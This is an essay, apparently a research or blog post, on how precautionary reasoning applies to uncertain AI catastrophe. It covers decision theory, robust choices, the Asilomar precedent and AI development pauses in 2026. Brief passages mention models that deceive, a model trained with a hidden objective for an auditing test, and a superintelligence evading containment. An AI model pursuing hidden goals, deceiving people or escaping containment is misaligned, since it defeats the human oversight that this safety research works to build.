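Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about how to treat harms that science hasn't established. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a mild precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. This principle doesn't require any particular measure. Stronger versions require precaution, or put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

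In the Cato Institute's *paralyzing principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Banning a new drug may prevent side effects but also let patients die of the disease the drug treats, so the principle rules out both banning the drug and approving it. The philosopher Neil Manson similarly argued that year that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, we must also reject the precaution if it could possibly lead to catastrophe. A pollution treaty, for example, might conceivably cause a depression that ends in nuclear war.

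Defenders of precaution reply by adding conditions. Hopster, a philosopher who reviews several of them, argues that a feared catastrophe must be at least minimally plausible to justify precautions. Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement". A stricter version, quoted in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), requires a "scientifically plausible mechanism" for the catastrophe.

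Whether an undescribed harm fails that test depends on how much detail a mechanism needs. "A more capable agent takes the resources that people live on" is a mechanism of a sort, and species have died out that way, but it leaves out how the agent would win. A regulator who insists on knowing how will never act against a cleverer opponent, but accepting any general story would mean having to act against almost everything. It seems sensible to require evidence on each general part of the story, such as whether training can produce systems that resist correction.

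Stephen Gardiner proposed the most influential set of conditions in 2006. He called the result the "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle", as Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change…*, recount. It is based on the philosopher John Rawls's defense of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner would use this rule only when four things are true:

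- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
- The outcomes under discussion are realistic.

The first condition fits AI well. Sunstein's *‘We simply do not know’* (2024) separates cases where people can define the outcomes but not their probabilities from cases where they don't know what kind of harm they face. It mentions extinction by AI as a possible example of an uncertain catastrophe. Extinction by an unknown method belongs mostly in the first group, because the outcome is clear and only how it would happen is unknown. The third condition also fits, while skeptics and believers disagree about the fourth.

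A halt to AI development does not easily meet the second condition. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and people care a great deal about that. Research meets the condition more easily because it requires giving up only money and some researchers' time.

But maximin doesn't by itself favor research, because extinction remains possible with or without a research program, and so the worst outcome is the same. A halt might also end in extinction, through evasion or war. A government that prefers research has to argue that research makes extinction less likely, which requires the comparison of probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid.

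Versions of the precautionary principle that override costs are also more demanding than the argument for research needs. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* discusses a formulation by the risk researcher Terje Aven that requires people either to take precautions or to give up the activity, without limiting them to cost-effective measures. The milder wording of the Rio Declaration is enough to support a cheap measure, such as research, against an irreversible loss.

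Precaution may not need a single rule. *There is no core to precaution* argues, in reply to Gardiner, that precaution consists of many different practices, and takes its examples from navigation. A captain in fog, for instance, may slow down, post a lookout and sound the horn. The lookout is useful before anyone knows whether the danger is a rock or another ship, though slowing down gives the crew more time to act on a warning.

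### What finding out is worth

Decision theory offers a way to estimate how much precautionary research is worth. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100, while restricting AI would cause a loss of 10 and certainly prevent the disaster. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that AI is dangerous, meaning that the disaster will happen unless someone restricts AI.

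Going ahead leads to an average loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than the loss of 10 from restricting AI. With perfect knowledge, a government would restrict AI only if it were dangerous, for an average loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

Real research misses things. If it detects a danger 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the average cost is

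(0.05 × 0.6 × 10) + (0.05 × 0.4 × 100) = 0.3 + 2 = 2.3,

so the research is worth 5 − 2.3 = 2.7. The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities of danger.

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Best choice without research | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of research that detects 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Go ahead | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 5% | Go ahead | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 10% | Either | 9 | 5.4 |
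| 20% | Restrict | 8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | Restrict | 5 | 0 |

Both values peak at a probability of 10%, where going ahead and restricting AI are equally good choices and a finding is most likely to change which is better. Above 10%, the government would restrict AI without research, so research helps only if it shows that restrictions aren't needed. At 20%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 9%, just enough to justify going ahead. At 50%, the same result lowers it only to 29%, so the government would restrict AI whatever the researchers found, and the research would have no value for this decision. Very worried people therefore have less reason than moderately worried people to ask for a study first, and more reason to ask for restrictions.

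The research also has zero value if the government would go ahead whatever it found. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. If that is settled policy, research that only detects danger can't help the people making it. *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures, says the tools to deliberately slow AI development don't exist yet. In the example, creating a workable way to restrict AI raises the value of the same research from zero to 2.7.

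False alarms make the research less valuable. If it also raised an alarm in 10% of cases where AI was safe, it would be worth 1.75 at a 5% risk. If it did so in more than about 28% of those cases, it would be worth nothing, because the chance of danger would stay below 10% even after an alarm. False alarms are likely when the hazard is vague, since almost any strange behavior can look like a sign of something terrible. Research that would reach the same conclusion whether or not AI was dangerous is useless. According to Lawfare, Amodei made a related point when he wrote that an honest search for evidence "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

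Not knowing what the harm would be should also make research less likely to detect it. With a 5% risk and no false alarms, the research is worth 4.5 units times the detection rate, so a program with a 6% chance of detecting the danger is worth 0.27 units. Even if each unit were only a trillion dollars, which values human extinction at less than a year of world output, the program would be worth up to $270 billion. The argument for precautionary research can therefore hold even if the research is very unlikely to detect the danger, as long as someone would act on the result.

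Some research makes AI safer instead of measuring the danger. In the example, a training method that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth 0.5, even if no government restricted anything.

### Choices that do tolerably well in many cases

The calculation still assumes a 5% risk, and people who disagree about the model won't accept one number. RAND's researchers on deep uncertainty suggest looking instead for a robust choice, one that does tolerably well under many different models. The table gives a small example with the same costs, plus 1 for research. Its last row assumes that AI is safe unless a restriction hands the lead to careless developers.

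| What turns out to be true | Go ahead | Research first | Restrict now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is harmless | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| AI is dangerous, and research finds out in time | 100 | 11 | 10 |
| AI is dangerous, and research misses it | 100 | 101 | 10 |
| Restriction itself causes the disaster | 0 | 1 | 110 |

"Research first" comes within one unit of the best choice in three rows, while each of the other options does so in only two. This comparison doesn't use probabilities, but the rows are not equally likely, and someone who thinks the third is the most realistic should prefer to restrict AI now. The third row also assumes the strong form of the premise that nobody can recognize the harm in time, so people who rely most on that premise have the weakest case for research alone.

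Robust planning is useful mainly for finding and repairing such weak points. A late discovery would be less harmful if research were combined with the preparations RAND proposed for imposing strict limits later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that advocates of AI policy favored measures that kept options open because they didn't know what form AI's effects would take.

### Lost benefits, tiny probabilities and research that backfires

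Precaution also counts against delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and many people alive today could die the same way if AI's medical benefits arrive late. About 60 million people die each year. If a year's delay postponed cures that would have saved a third of them, 20 million more people would die. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a 0.25% chance of extinction carries the same expected deaths, so on these assumptions a one-year delay saves lives on balance only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points.

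This is a good objection to careless delay, and people who favor a pause should answer it. It barely applies to research done alongside development. Moving researchers and computers from medicine to safety would lead to some preventable deaths, but far fewer than stopping development would.

Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that tiny probabilities of vast losses can justify almost anything applies to research too. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save an enormous number of lives in return. However small a probability you give the promise, the stranger can name a number of lives large enough to outweigh your doubt, so if only expected value matters, you should hand over the wallet.

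The argument for research avoids Pascal's mugging if it counts only people alive today. The loss then can't exceed about eight billion deaths, so a small enough probability makes the danger negligible. David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% for an AI catastrophe, treated as a chance of extinction, comes to 1,600 expected deaths. At $1 million per life, removing 1% of that risk would be worth $16 million, enough to pay for a modest research group but not a halt to AI development. Most published estimates are thousands of times higher, so they don't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical loss.

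Anyone who does count all possible future people needs another answer. One, which Manson and others gave to Pascal's original wager, is that unlikely stories also come in opposing pairs. For every mugger who rewards payment, another might punish it. Similarly, a tiny chance that some research on AI saves the world may be balanced by a tiny chance that it dooms it. The argument for research therefore still needs evidence that the research is more likely to save the world than to doom it.

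The most practical objection is that research may miss its target if nobody has described the hazard. Amodei accepts that this was true in the past. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" He compares studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can deceive and act on their own well enough to be worth studying. That may be true, but a critic in 2030 could argue that the models of 2026 were also too primitive to study usefully.

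One test suggests that researchers can find a problem nobody has described to them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. The result is encouraging and shows what access investigators need, but people had planted the fault, and the model was no more capable than they were.

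Safety research can also speed up AI development. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI systems from human preferences, partly as safety research. OpenAI later used this approach to build ChatGPT, which helped start the commercial race. The approach also made models easier to direct, so people still dispute whether it reduced the danger overall. Funders can lower the risk by favoring work that is useful against many kinds of harm and does little to make models more capable, such as better containment, incident reporting and tests of whether a system can be shut down. They can also delay publishing a dangerous result. These measures don't remove the problem, and a program that did more to advance AI than to control it would not satisfy the fourth premise.

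### Asilomar

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters into bacteria of a kind that live in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked laboratories everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, even though nobody had shown that the resulting organisms would harm anyone.

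About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under rules that matched the precautions to a rough guess at the danger. The safest experiments needed only ordinary care. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the scientists postponed the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the plan into formal guidelines in 1976.

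Researchers then tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to it. The DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes relaxed the rules as such evidence came in. This is close to the approach the argument supports, because a short pause and modest precautions gave people time to gather the evidence that changed the rules.

Asilomar is less helpful as a model for AI than it looks. The biologists couldn't fully specify the harm, but they could name possible sources, including tumor viruses, toxins and antibiotic resistance. A superintelligence might look for ways around its containment, which bacteria don't do. Researchers can also test bacteria on mice instead of people, but no present system is as good a substitute for a superintelligence. Most of the laboratories depended on public money, so a funding agency could enforce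 the rules. The biotechnology industry barely existed at the time, whereas AI companies face pressure from competitors and investors.

The voluntary Asilomar rules did nothing to stop the Soviet Union, which had secretly begun using the new genetics to develop biological weapons. The meeting also has a good reputation partly because no disaster followed, but if the danger was always small, there probably wouldn't have been one without the rules either.

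### Buying time for research

AI companies have started to experiment with pauses of their own. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first large stage of its training, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company did this to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said companies had to slow down enough to develop it safely.

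His September essay had set the larger goal of gaining an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities, which he argued could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time on alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what Anthropic's measures would achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate delays to superintelligence. Each waiting period in the table begins when a company finishes a new model, and the company can't use that model to develop better ones until the period ends.

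| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

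The six-week delay gains so little time because the company's other research continues. Waiting periods gain more, but research can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes the longer one for legislation, but neither comes close to a year.

The work that Anthropic's delay frees staff to do may matter more than the delay itself. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects including alignment. If they worked only on those projects for six weeks, that would come to over 11 person-years of work, and more if they stayed longer. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether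 the delay might just be a natural gap between stages of training. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, but the evaluators with employee-like access to Anthropic could check what the staff and computers did.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines when delay reduces the danger. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and making it safer. Risk comes both from using a dangerous AI system and from training a stronger one. Slowing down without learning anything can raise the total risk, because people are exposed to each system for longer.

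The main example assumes that developing AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of control that people might survive. These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments, which Gan uses as a scenario, not an estimate. In the example, a regulator wants to keep each month's risk under a ceiling. It also wants to delay progress by no more than a year so that a rival can't catch up.

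One plan that can do both spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows the original development schedule a year late. By then computing power has quadrupled, so making AI more capable takes an eighth of the company's computers instead of half, and the company can keep using the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything in the first two years.

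If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises. If it achieves nothing, one of the proposed limits on research computing raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. So the case for restricting development to make time for research depends on how productive safety research is, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured.

Gan's model is also relevant to Amodei's worry about starting too early. If safety research triples in productivity as AI improves, and half of what people learn at the start becomes useless by the end, the best time to start a one-year safety pause is about nine months into the 18-month period. Pausing then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for pausing immediately. In this scenario, at least, waiting for better models to study gains only about three points, which is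 small compared with the danger of waiting too long.

Lifland doubts that one or two years would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China. The AI Futures Project's own plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Amodei is more optimistic about how much a short delay could achieve. They disagree partly about how productive safety research is, which researchers could start to measure by repeating Anthropic's hidden-objective test. They could plant different faults in many models, give some teams six more weeks than others, and count how many additional faults those teams found and fixed. Like anyone studying a harm that nobody can yet describe, the teams wouldn't know what they were looking for.
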